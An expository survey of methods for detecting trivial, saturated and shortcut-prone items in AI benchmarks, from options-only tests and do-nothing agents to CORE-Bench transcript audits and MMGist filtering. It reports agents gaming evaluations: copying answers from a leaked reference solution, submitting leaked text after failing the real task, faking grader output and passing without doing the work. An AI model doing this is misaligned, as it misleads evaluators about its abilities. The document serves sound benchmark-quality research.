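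### Whether a pass without the question is always a flaw

A model that never saw a question can't have passed by understanding it as written, but it may still have used some of the knowledge the question was meant to test. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the answer options from three benchmarks and asked some of them to write out their reasoning. All twelve scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

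Some of the reasoning was shallow. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine without seeing the question, reasoning that the other options belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

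More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false options, or worked out what the question must have been. When a model guessed the question for an ARC item, its guess had the same meaning as the real question 83% of the time if it answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered incorrectly. The models might have seen some of these questions in training, although none of the guesses repeated a question word for word. The models' written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to how they reached their answers, though it passed several checks for consistency with those answers.

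*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, uses this distinction to test individual items. Models see only the options, choose an answer and guess the question. A judging model then compares the guess with the real question. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the models answer correctly but guess the question incorrectly. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. The judging model agreed with human labels 82% of the time.

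This rule can wrongly flag an item when a model picks the right option by luck and guesses the wrong question. Such false alarms may help explain why ten models that saw the full questions scored 77% on both the flagged items and the others. The rule also excuses too many items if the benchmark is meant to test reading. A model that infers a QuALITY question from its options and answers it from general knowledge has not read the article. In a science quiz, however, inferring and answering a question this way uses much of the knowledge that the quiz is about.

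Success after rewording is also ambiguous, because a model that passes every rephrased version may have mastered the work or may be using a shortcut that the rewording left in place. Rephrasing the exothermic question would still have left only one option from outside the kitchen, so the researchers had to change the options to expose the shortcut.

### Changing the wrong options

Multiple-choice items get much of their difficulty from their wrong options. When Song and Park replaced the wrong options with city names, average accuracy on MMLU rose from 60.2% to 98.6%. An item can therefore become saturated because its wrong options are implausible, even if the question is hard.

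Their main purpose was to find broken items. A model should answer correctly once the wrong options are absurd, so a failure suggests that the item is broken. The models still failed 30 items across the four benchmarks after the change, and human reviewers found that the change itself had caused 21 of these failures. For example, a city name is often a correct answer when a question asks which option does *not* belong to a group. The other nine items had possible faults, such as a wrong answer key or fractions that software had converted into dates. In a separate check on 373 MMLU questions that experts had reviewed, nine questions were flawed. The method flagged two of them and did not flag any sound questions.

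Song and Park also looked for warning signs in the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. They recorded two numbers for each item: the probability of the model's preferred option, and how evenly the remaining probability is spread over the other options. For an item with k options, the second number is

H = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂(k − 1)

where the sum runs over the options that the model did not choose and their probabilities p are rescaled to add up to 1. If a model gives four options 91%, 3%, 3% and 3%, H is 1. If it gives them 91%, 9%, 0% and 0%, H is 0, because only one wrong option competes with the model's choice.

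Song and Park plot every item by these two numbers, call the result a probability landscape, and use the average distance between its points to measure how varied a benchmark's items are. By this measure, MMLU (0.479) was more varied than ARC (0.404), where the models were nearly certain of most answers. The method works only for whole benchmarks, because different models' values of H for the same item were almost unrelated. A low value is therefore not a reason to remove an item.

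Eltahir and colleagues made the wrong options more competitive by combining the options of several questions about the same article into one list and asking models to match each question with its answer. With five questions and 20 options, the strongest model's accuracy on QuALITY fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, while that of a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. The weaker model apparently got much of its original score by ruling out the few wrong options written for each question. When the researchers filled the longer list with unrelated wrong options instead, all the text models did at least as well as on the original questions, so the length of the list does not explain the drop.

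### Changing the agent

An item can be sound and still be useless for a particular comparison. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, describes experiments with small coding agents that repair reported problems in public Python projects. Six versions of an agent, all built on the same 31-billion-parameter model, attempted the same 70 tasks and solved between 37 and 44 of them. All six versions had the same outcome on 45 tasks, which implies that at least 19 tasks were solved by all six and at least 8 by none. Only the other 25 tasks could contribute to a comparison, and some of those outcomes may have differed by luck. Nguyen detected no difference between any two versions.

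A second experiment shows how much luck can affect scores. An unchanged agent built on a smaller model attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so all the variation between runs came from the remaining 35. A modification that raised the pass rate by ten percentage points on those 35 tasks alone would raise the total score by only 2.7 points. Nguyen tried three modifications that had gained 1.0 to 6.2 points in early tests. On new tasks, their estimated effects were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and none met the standard for success that Nguyen had set in advance.

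The 10 tasks that the agent always solved may be trivial, but eight successes in a row are compatible with a true pass rate as low as 69%. If several versions of an agent all get the same result on an item, the item doesn't distinguish between those versions, but the differences between them may be small. To call the item trivial in general, an evaluator would need to test a wider range of models and check for shortcuts.

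The table below matches the results of these tests with the most likely diagnosis.

| Change | Result | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| New wording or data, same work | Models still pass | Saturated, unless every version has the same shortcut |
| New wording or data, same work | Models now fail | The original was easy by accident, for example because models had memorized it |
| Question, passage or image withheld | Models pass more often than by guessing | Shortcut, unless models infer the missing part and the benchmark tests only the knowledge they use |
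| Question, passage or image withheld | Accuracy falls to the guessing level | No shortcut that these models can use without the missing part |
| Helper document withheld | Agents still pass | The item doesn't need the document, or the document is no help |
| Different versions of the agent | Same outcome for all | The item doesn't register this difference, but might register a larger one |

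## Finding trivial items by inspecting the environment and the transcript

Altering an item usually means running capable models again, but evaluators can find many trivial items before any model attempts them by checking what the environment contains and what the grader accepts. Once agents have attempted an item, their transcripts often show how they passed.

### Running an agent that does nothing

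The simplest check is to run an agent that does nothing. This can be a program with no model that returns an empty answer and leaves the environment untouched. It should fail every item. If it passes one, the grader is accepting an empty answer or an untouched environment as success. A check of this kind found four core items in the computer-game benchmark OpenGameEval that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

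On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline items. These are the items in which the right response is to refuse the customer's request. The grader compares the final database of bookings with the one that correct handling would have produced, and a refusal leaves the database unchanged. An agent that looks up the ticket, checks the rules and refuses therefore gets the same mark as an agent that does nothing. The same is true of 6% of the retail items. The GPT-4o agent passed 35% of the airline items, fewer than the do-nothing agent.

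A grader can wrongly accept a reply that contains too much, as well as an empty one. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass another 2% of the airline items, and 3.6% of the retail items, by returning everything in the database, because the grader only checked that the reply contained the right text. In WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, some items have no valid answer, and the language model that graded them accepted an empty reply.

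A do-nothing agent can't find shortcuts that require an action, such as opening a results file. But its score is a baseline for other scores, and Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders publish it. They found no score for a trivial agent in the reports on seven benchmarks they assessed, including SWE-bench Verified, τ-bench and WebArena.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues collected checks like this in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which draws on 17 widely used agent benchmarks and on faults that other researchers had reported. It covers task validity (ten checks), outcome validity and reporting.

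| Check | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| 1. State the versions of tools and software packages | Agents fail because they assume a different version |
| 2. Keep outside services available and within usage limits | Agents fail because a service refuses their requests |
| 3. Detect interruptions to those services and stop the run | Outages count as failures by the agent |
| 4. Clear all data left by earlier runs | Agents find old answers |
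| 5. Isolate the agent from the correct answers | Agents read or alter what the grader uses |
| 6. Freeze the environment when the benchmark is released | Items break when a website changes |
| 7. Verify the reference answers | The grader rejects right answers |
| 8. Verify that each task is solvable | Agents face impossible or ambiguous tasks |
| 9. Include a program that solves each task automatically | Nobody knows whether the task and its grader work together |
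| 10. Investigate odd results in trial runs | Bugs in the benchmark go unnoticed |

Most of these checks protect agents from failing unfairly, but checks 4 and 5 deal directly with shortcuts. KernelBench, which asks for fast programs for graphics processors, failed check 4 because it left correct results in the processor's memory. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, failed check 5 because it kept its tests where an agent could change them and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

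If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, those may contain shortcuts. In trial runs of CVE-Bench, a computer-security benchmark, agents kept succeeding at one type of attack. Zhu and colleagues found that the agents could contact a server directly when they were supposed to make the attacked website do it. After the researchers blocked direct access, the agents' success rates fell by 10%.

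Seven of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed failed part of the task-validity list, but τ-bench got full marks on all ten checks. Although the paper uses τ-bench's do-nothing result as an example of poor task validity, the detailed assessment records the problem under outcome validity, as a final state that is too easy to match. A benchmark can therefore pass every task-validity check and still contain items that an agent solves by doing nothing, so evaluators should also run a do-nothing agent.

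### Looking for answers in the environment

An evaluator can also search an item's files for the correct answer, or for anything the grader uses to determine it. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that would have failed this check. The task comes from TMax, a collection of more than 14,000 environments for training agents that work by typing commands. Each TMax task has an instruction, an environment and a grader, as benchmark items do, although TMax is not itself a benchmark.

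In a task meant to test audio understanding, the agent was supposed to recover a 3 × 3 matrix from a voice memo and write a program that applies it to any three numbers. However, the environment also contained the reference solution, a program that the grader ran to get the correct outputs. The agent opened it, found that the matrix had only three non-zero entries (2.5, −1.5 and 4.2), and copied them into its own program. The agent noted that "the audio file wasn't needed", and its program was correct and passed every test.

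The transcript doesn't show whether this agent could have understood the audio, because it never tried. In another TMax transcript, the agent had to recover scrolling text from a video, and the correct text was in the environment. It first tried to read the video, but its version scored 0.368 for similarity to the correct text, below the required 0.85. It then submitted the correct text and passed. A search of the files would have found both faults, but only the transcript shows that the agent's own attempt at the video task fell short.

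Searching for an answer can also turn up innocent matches, so some reviewers require stronger evidence. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write new tasks for other agents. A language model judge rejects any task with one of eight defects, including that the solver can reach the answer without doing the task. A defect counts only if the judge points to the file and line that prove it. Another defect is using a forbidden model to write the task. In the first full run, every match for the name of such a model was innocent, because agents come across these names in help pages and file listings.

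Luo and colleagues also give a test for weak graders that needs no model. A reviewer lists every condition the grader checks, then crosses out each one that a properly formatted file of wrong values would meet. If no conditions are left, the grader never checks whether the answer is right.

Reading a benchmark's code can expose faults that the agent can't see. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes one in MedAgentBench, which tests agents on medical records. When an agent submits a change to a record, it receives a message that the request succeeded, but the benchmark has no code to make the change. The grader checks the messages because there is no changed record to inspect. A pass is therefore evidence that the agent can write a suitable request, but not that the request would work.

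### What CORE-Bench asks agents to do

The most detailed published example of transcript reading concerns CORE-Bench, in which agents use the code from scientific papers to reproduce their results. Each task comes from a package on the website Code Ocean that contains a paper's code and data and the software needed to run the code. The agent answers questions about the results, such as the highest value in a figure, and passes the task only if all its answers are correct. The UK government's *core bench* documentation lists 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. Half of the papers are for developing agents and half are for testing them.

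The benchmark has three difficulty levels. The questions about a paper are the same at each level, but the agent gets less help as the difficulty rises.

| Level | What the agent gets | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of a successful run | Find the answers in the text, files and figures |
| Medium | The code, a Dockerfile (a recipe for setting up the right software) and instructions for using it | Set up the software, run the code and find the answers |
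| Hard | The code, the data and a README file | Install the software, work out what to run, get it running and find the answers |

Princeton University's *CORE*, an early description of CORE-Bench, states that agents at the lowest difficulty level don't run any code. *CORE-Bench Medium*, the leaderboard page for the middle level, describes that level mainly as a test of whether agents can use a terminal.

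If a results file is left in a Hard task, the agent can answer part of the task from that file without running anything, as it could in an Easy task.

*Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* reported that the best agent passed 22% of the Hard tasks when Princeton researchers released CORE-Bench in 2024. Later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Claude Opus 4.5 with a different scaffold. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives this agent 77.8% by automatic grading and 95.5% after people checked the grades. The automatic grader had wrongly failed the agent on eight of the 45 test tasks, and correcting this raised its passes from 35 to 43. The maintainers then declared CORE-Bench solved.

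### Reading the transcripts

Nadgir and colleagues used this moment to check what the passes and failures meant. They put the transcripts through Docent, a tool in which a language model looks for behaviours that the researchers have described. Their rubric had three parts:

1. If the grader recorded a failure, did the agent in fact do the task properly and give a defensible answer?
2. If the grader recorded a pass, did the agent fail to reproduce the paper correctly or skip the right final calculation?
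3. In any task, could the agent get the answer from a file that existed before the run, either by reading it or by a very simple operation such as counting?

The researchers also read the transcripts of all failed tasks and of all tasks the language model had flagged. They compared the grader's mark with what the agent had done, and used the comparison to decide what to change.

| Grader's mark | Reproduced the paper properly? | Calculated the answer properly? | Decision |
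|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Pass | No | Yes | Keep |
| Pass | Yes or no | No | Remove |
| Fail | Yes | Yes | Edit the task or the grader |
| Fail | At least one of the two is "no" | At least one of the two is "no" | Keep, because the agent made the error |
| Fail | Not possible | Not possible | Remove |

The second row covers agents that ran only the part of the code they needed or wrote their own short script. Nadgir and colleagues accepted this if the agent calculated the answer, but objected if it guessed the answer or took it from an existing file.

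### Errors and shortcuts in CORE-Bench Hard

Fifteen of the 45 Hard tasks contained errors. Seven had faulty graders, four were unsolvable, three had unclear or mistaken questions, and one had a wrong reference answer. In one task, for example, the same accuracy figure appeared unrounded in a text file and rounded in a chart. The grader had only the rounded value, so it rejected agents that reported the unrounded one.

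The transcripts also showed that 20 tasks had shortcuts, where an agent could easily get an answer from an existing file. Four of these were among the 15 tasks with errors, so 31 tasks had at least one fault and 14 had none.

Some questions had shortcuts even though no file contained the answer. One question asked how many counter-arguments about methods an original study's authors had made after others failed to replicate it. The data included a table with a row for each case and a column that recorded whether it contained such an argument. An agent could count the rows marked "true" with a single command, without running the paper's code. Another question asked for the label of the blue line in a chart. The plotting software assigns colours in a fixed order, so an agent could guess the label without drawing the chart.

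Whether the row-counting example is a shortcut is a matter of judgment. Nadgir and colleagues accept an agent's own short script if it performs the right calculation, and counting rows is a calculation. They still treat it as a shortcut because the operation is so simple that success is almost no evidence that the agent can reproduce research code. Another evaluator could reasonably draw the line elsewhere, and would then count more or fewer than 20 tasks.

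### How the researchers built version 1.1

Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 of the 31 faulty tasks and edited the other 15, which left 29 of the original 45. They added ten new tasks from 27 candidates screened in the same way, for a total of 39. The result, CORE-Bench v1.1, is a corrected version of the Hard level. They did not intend it to be more difficult.

Because many tasks ask several questions, the researchers could drop or rewrite a question that had a shortcut and keep the rest of the task. They removed only 16 tasks in all, so they must have edited and kept at least four of the 20 that had shortcuts. They also changed the grader to accept unrounded results and, for some questions, more than one answer.

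The corrections reduced computer science from 18 tasks to 13 and social science from 14 to 10, and increased medicine from 13 to 16. A difference between an agent's scores on the two versions could therefore partly reflect which subjects it handles well.

### Why the faults appeared so late

Early agents seldom got far enough to use a leftover answer, often because they could not install compatible versions of the software. Nadgir and colleagues argue that the same obstacle hid the grading errors. When nearly every attempt fails, people have no reason to suspect the grader over one more failure, but they notice when a strong agent does everything right and still fails.

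In one case, the researchers ran a paper's code three times while writing the task and got the same answer each time. Several agents later failed the task without any visible mistake, so the researchers ran the code twice more and found that the answer changed from run to run.

This explanation is more convincing for the errors than for some of the shortcuts. A builder can search for a leftover answer as soon as the benchmark is finished, without running an agent. This works well for a distinctive value like 0.4929241 but poorly for a small whole number, which will appear in many files for unrelated reasons. A search would also miss the counter-argument question, because the total need not be written down anywhere. Builders could have found some of the 20 shortcuts early by searching, but others became obvious only when an agent used them.

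### When running a supplied script is trivial

If an item supplies a script and asks for its output, the agent only has to run the script. Whether that makes the item trivial depends on the benchmark's specification. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) makes the same point about reading files and using saved results. In CORE-Bench, the task is to read existing output at the Easy level and to run the code as instructed at the Medium level. If every agent succeeds on a Medium item, the item is saturated but not faulty. The same item would have a shortcut if the evaluator presented it as a test of designing an analysis, because the supplied script already contains the design.

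It also matters whether the script runs. Nadgir and colleagues studied 390 attempts by ten agents on version 1.1. Claude Opus 4.6 read the answer from the text output of unmodified code in 41% of cases with one scaffold and 21% with another. Even these cases may have involved real work, because an agent that doesn't change the paper's code may still have to install old software or move data to where the code expects it.

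Most attempts needed repair. In 269 attempts, the agent found the cause of a problem and fixed it, and 95.2% of these passed. In 59, the agent gave up on the original code and wrote its own version, and only 67.8% of these passed. The two groups make up 84% of all attempts if no attempt is counted in both.

In one task, a program crashed because its folder's name was too long for the way its parts communicated. Several agents traced the crash to this limit and fixed it by changing a setting so that the program no longer communicated that way. Another agent on the same task found its data folder empty because the links in it were broken. Instead of repairing the links, it looked up the paper's published results on the web and reported a figure from the wrong experiment. A low pass rate on this task would partly reflect failed shortcuts, and an evaluator could learn this only from the transcripts.

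Of the 56 failed attempts, 14 ran out of time while the agent tried one unsuccessful repair after another, and six failed because of missing or incompatible software. Running a supplied script is therefore far from trivial in version 1.1 as a whole, although it may be trivial in some tasks. It was also not the only difficulty, since the agent calculated or reported the wrong quantity in 18 other failed attempts.

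To identify those tasks, an evaluator could write a simple program that runs the most obvious script in each folder and reports the last number the script prints. Any item this program passes requires no repair and little judgement. Such an item may still be useful for checking that an agent can follow a simple instruction, but a pass would be poor evidence that the agent can reproduce research.

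Even a sound set of tasks may be easier than the work it represents. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that CORE-Bench draws its tasks from Code Ocean packages and so favours projects that already run. In some fields, more than half of computational results cannot be reproduced even with the original code and data. A 95% pass rate on CORE-Bench therefore doesn't mean an agent could reproduce 95% of published papers.

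### What transcript reading can miss

Researchers who read transcripts find only what they think to look for. The rubric for CORE-Bench covered existing files and simple operations, so a language model using it could overlook other kinds of shortcuts. People read the transcripts of all failed tasks but read those of passed tasks only if the model had flagged them, so a shortcut the model missed would probably have stayed in the benchmark.

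Some faults appear only when a particular agent runs into them. Nadgir and colleagues built a second set of tasks, mostly from physics and engineering, to test whether agents do as well in other fields. They started with 30 tasks, checked them using the transcripts of three agents, and had 24 after removing some and adding others. When they ran 12 more agents, they found further errors in the new transcripts and removed another five tasks.

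The choice of model can make an even larger difference. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined passes on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, and counted a pass as unearned if the agent had not shown the intended ability. On matched tasks, the share of unearned passes was 24% for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5, 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. The models had different scaffolds and access, and the newest ones passed fewer of the tasks with shortcuts, so these figures do not measure how inclined each model is to cheat. But an evaluator who read only GPT-6 Astra's passes could easily have concluded that the benchmark had no shortcuts.

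Language models that act as judges also need checking. Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read the instruction, environment and grader of each TMax task and choose one of eight verdicts, such as "clean", "answer leak" or "task trivial". They then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 120 of the tasks, 15 from each verdict, without seeing GPT-5.4's choices. The two models agreed on only 22.5% of these tasks, partly because the categories overlap. For example, the voice-memo task was labelled "task trivial", but "answer leak" would have fitted just as well.

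On the simpler question of whether a task was clean or defective, the two models' verdicts matched 83.3% of the time. GPT-5.4 had labeled 105 of the 120 tasks defective, so a judge that labeled every task defective would have matched it more often, 87.5% of the time. Claude confirmed 94 of the 105 defective verdicts but only 6 of the 15 clean ones. A clean verdict from one model is therefore weak evidence that a task is sound. A defective verdict is more reliable, but some of the agreement on defective tasks may only reflect Claude's tendency to label tasks defective, since it did so for most of the tasks that GPT-5.4 had labeled clean.

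*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* tries to make such verdicts more precise by having the judge separately record the weakness in the benchmark, what the agent did about it, and whether the resulting score is misleading. An agent may ignore a leftover answer, come across it by accident, or use it deliberately. If no agent has used it, the current scores may be accurate, but the item still needs attention because a later agent might use it. Nadgir and colleagues likewise plan to keep updating version 1.1 as new transcripts reveal more faults.

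## The case for removing trivial items

The simplest response to a trivial item is to delete it. People who favour deletion give four reasons. Trivial items cost money to run and return no information. They squeeze scores into a narrow band near the top, make the headline score look like evidence of abilities that nobody tested, and hide the items on which models still differ. The most detailed example is *MMGist*, a benchmark made by deleting more than two thirds of the items in 18 existing benchmarks.

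### How MMGist's builders chose what to delete

The 18 source benchmarks test vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The benchmarks contain 23,250 items on subjects from geometry to medical scans. The builders applied three filters, one after another.

| Filter | Items removed | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Models can answer without the image | 9,465 | 13,785 |
| Nearly all models answer correctly with the image | 4,954 | 8,831 |
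| The item is faulty | 1,569 | 7,262 |

For the first filter, five smaller models from different companies answered every question eight times without seeing the image. The builders deleted a yes-or-no item if the average accuracy was above 80%, and any other item if it was above 50%. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, the models averaged 66.7% without the diagrams. Luck probably explains only some of the deletions. If each model had picked one of four options at random and repeated it all eight times, at least three of the five would have been right on about 10% of items, but the filter removed 40.7%.

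For the second filter, 12 models, from lightweight to flagship, answered each remaining item eight times with the image, and the builders deleted items with an average accuracy above 90%. This removed 74.1% of the remaining items from CountBench, which tests counting, and none from ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles.

Before any filtering, about 11,550 of the 23,250 items (49.7%) were above the 90% line. Only 4,954 of these were left when the builders applied the second filter, so the first must have removed about 6,600. So more than half of the items that looked saturated were ones that models could often answer without the image.

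The third filter dealt with items that look hard because they are faulty. Of the 695 original items that none of the 12 models solved, people confirmed that 27.8%, about 193, were defective. These had a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question, or a grader that rejected correct answers if they were worded differently. Deleting only the easy items would have increased the share of defective items in the benchmark.

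To find faulty items, the builders wrote five rules, such as flagging an item when most models gave the same answer and it differed from the answer key. The rules flagged 5,477 of the 8,831 items. Five large models then judged each flagged item twice, the second time with access to one another's first verdicts. If at least three agreed on a fault, human experts made the final decision.

### The cost of running items that everyone passes

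Running Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model, once on all 18 benchmarks took 775 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The final set has 31.2% of the items, so *MMGist* estimates that using it saves about 69% of that time, or more than 500 GPU hours. The real saving is probably smaller, because the estimate assumes that every item takes the same time, and models tend to reason for longer on hard items, which are the ones the builders kept.

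The filtering also uses model answers, about 2.25 million for the first two filters. Testing a model on the final set instead of the full pool saves about 128,000 answers, at eight per item, so the filtering saves more answers than it uses after about 18 models. That makes it worthwhile for a public benchmark, and the builders themselves tested 27 models, but a company that wants to compare three would use far more answers than it saved.

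Agent items are far more expensive to run. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks, was released in August 2026 and allows up to eight hours per attempt. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) in its leaderboard run, an average of about 330 million for each of the 66 tasks. A task that every agent passes probably uses fewer tokens than average, but it still adds to the bill without helping to show which agent is better.

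Evaluators can keep most of the saving without removing easy items by running them less often, for example once per model instead of eight times. But some organizations exclude items for reasons other than cost. Artificial Analysis, which publishes a widely used ranking of models, leaves 30 of the 70 physics problems in CritPt v2 out of the score used in that ranking, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It still runs all 70 problems five times, so leaving the 30 out of the score doesn't save money.

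### Scores squeezed into a narrow band

If every model passes the same 80 of a benchmark's 100 items, all scores fall between 80% and 100%. *KAIO* (2025), a set of hard questions in Korean, argues that small differences in this range mean little. Above about 80%, many of the remaining errors come from ambiguous questions and inconsistent labels, so a gap between 85% and 90% may reflect faults in the benchmark more than ability. The warning is reasonable, but the 80% line is a rule of thumb, and a carefully checked benchmark could support finer comparisons.

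Terminal-Bench's maintainers released version 3.0 in July 2026 and gave this compression as a reason for writing harder tasks. They published scores for six models on the old and new versions.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
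| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

The gap between the best and worst of the six grew from 9.2 points to 19.5, and the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 to 12.7. But version 3.0 also added harder tasks from a wider range of work, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of removing easy tasks.

*MMGist* is closer to a test of removal alone, because all the remaining items come from the original pool. The gap between the average scores of the five best and five worst models grew from 26.9 points to 32.3, an increase of 20%. The paper's headline figure is a 78% improvement in discrimination, measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their mean).

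Most of that increase comes from the lower mean. The standard deviation of the 27 scores rose by about 20%, from 9.6 points to 11.5, while the mean fell from 62.0 to 41.7. Subtracting 20 points from every model's original score would raise the coefficient of variation by nearly half without making any two models easier to tell apart. The 20% rise in standard deviation better measures how much the scores spread out.

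Even that increase is small for a benchmark that lost more than two thirds of its items. The gaps would have grown far more if every model had passed all the deleted items, so many of those items must still have separated some models, probably the weaker ones.

Evaluators can also reduce compression by giving easy material less weight. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) weights each benchmark by how well it has recently separated the top models, so a saturated benchmark counts for less without having to be deleted.

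### A headline score that suggests too much

Readers will assume that a model had to interpret the images to score well on questions about them, so items it can answer without doing so make the score misleading. In the original pool, the 27 models averaged 72.9% on the items that *MMGist* groups as Expert Knowledge. After filtering, they averaged 40.3%. Their average on Visual Logic, where general knowledge is less help in guessing the answer, fell much less, from 31.1% to 22.5%. Only 15.7% of the items from MMMU, a university-level benchmark and one of the two sources for Expert Knowledge, remained after filtering.

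The average score across all the benchmarks fell by 20.3 points, and the builders conclude that shortcuts and saturated items had inflated the original scores. Their conclusion is convincing for the shortcut items.

The case for removal is less convincing for saturated items. A model that correctly counts the objects in a picture has shown that it can count them, even if every other model can too. Deleting items because models pass them lowers the average on any benchmark, even a sound one. The filtered average of 41.7% measures performance on items chosen partly because they are hard for current models, so it is not a more accurate measure of visual understanding than the unfiltered 62.0%.

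Evaluators can also avoid giving a misleading impression by keeping the items and publishing a baseline next to the score, such as the same model's score without the images. Readers can then see how much of the result depends on the ability being tested.

### Hiding the items on which models differ

An average over many easy items and a few hard ones can hide how models perform on the hard ones. This gets worse as a benchmark ages. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items saturate first, so a shrinking share of the items can still distinguish models.

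In the filtered scores from *MMGist*, large open models, which anyone can download, nearly match closed commercial ones at reading diagrams and text in images (58.8% against 62.5%). But they are 16.5 points behind on Expert Knowledge and 10 points behind on medical images. A single model's scores can also vary widely across categories. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scores 77.2% on spatial questions and 31.5% on Visual Logic.

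However, removing the easy items barely changed the models' overall ranking. The rank correlation between the original and filtered scores is 0.98, and 25 of the 27 models moved by no more than two places. The exceptions were GPT-5, which fell from fifth to eighth, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which fell from 18th to 22nd. This supports the argument about cost, since a cheaper benchmark ranks the models in nearly the same order. But it weakens the claim that trivial items hide important differences, at least for a group of models as varied as this one.

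The claim is stronger for a group of leading models, which differ on fewer items. When CritPt was new, in January 2026, VentureBeat reported that the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 11.5%. When the second version came out later that year, seven frontier models each solved 30 of its 70 problems in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis now ranks models by their average on the other 40.

But the company also reports results for all 70 problems as a separate evaluation. Readers can look at the hard problems on their own, which resolves the complaint about hidden differences without deleting the easy ones.

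### Adversarial, difficult and legible tasks

All four arguments concern items already in a benchmark. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) argues for keeping trivial items out from the start. Bercovich has written and reviewed tasks for Terminal-Bench since August 2025, and thinks many tasks are weak because people write them like prompts. People writing prompts add hints, examples and reminders to help the model succeed, but a benchmark task is meant to test whether the model can succeed without them.

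Bercovich's guidelines say that tasks should be adversarial, difficult and legible. An adversarial task gives the agent no unnecessary help and no way to pass without doing the work. Bercovich objects to loopholes even if today's models wouldn't use them: "Benchmarks have to be resistant to being gamed, or they are unworthy." Bercovich helped audit five public benchmarks for terminal agents, and the audit found that agents could pass more than 15% of the tasks by exploiting such weaknesses, for example by faking the output that the grader checks for. Bercovich suggests looking for these weaknesses before release by giving an agent details of the tests, asking it to cheat, and reading what it does.

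A task's difficulty should come from the problem itself. If an agent fails because it put a dollar sign in a field meant to hold only a number, the task mostly tests formatting, a kind of difficulty Bercovich calls clerical. Adding more files to process, or limiting the computer's memory without telling the agent, also makes a task harder in an uninteresting way. Anyone who deletes easy items should therefore check why the remaining ones are hard.

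A legible task has a short, clear goal and a result that people can check. In one of Bercovich's own tasks, the agent must install Windows XP on a simulated computer and leave it at the login screen. The instructions are brief, but the agent has to build a custom installation disc that supplies every answer a person would normally enter during setup. The grader searches the virtual disk for 12 Windows files and compares a screenshot with images of the real login screen. The task was too slow for the official benchmark because the installation alone takes 30 to 60 minutes.

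For version 3, Terminal-Bench adopted a rule that a task is generally too easy if an average undergraduate could solve it in under a few days. Bercovich says many tasks that seemed reasonable for version 2 would now be too easy. The rule keeps out work that agents can probably do already, but it measures difficulty for people, which can be very different from difficulty for models. For example, a model can search a million lines of logs in seconds, but GPT-5 once got stuck after opening a text editor it could not operate. Bercovich therefore recommends running tasks on several leading models and studying the models' failures.

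But under this rule, a benchmark has no tasks that a student could finish in a day or two, so it will not show whether agents do such everyday work reliably. Many people who buy agents would like to know that.

### From MMLU to MMLU-Pro and beyond

Developers have been replacing easy benchmarks with harder ones for years. MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, was the standard measure of language models in 2023. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it in March of that year, and more than a year later the leading models still scored 86% or 87%. In June 2024, Wang, Ma and colleagues presented a successor, *MMLU-Pro*.

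MMLU-Pro gave the MMLU questions to eight small models and deleted the 5,886 that more than four of them answered correctly. Luck can explain few of these deletions, because if all eight models had guessed among four options, fewer than 3% of the questions would have been deleted. MMLU-Pro then added harder questions from other sources, corrected or removed faulty ones, and added more wrong options. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo grew from one point on MMLU to nine on MMLU-Pro.

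Wang and colleagues made all these changes together, so it is unclear from that result how much of the wider gap came from deleting easy questions. Results from Chandak and colleagues suggest that the new options may also have made the right answers easier to spot.

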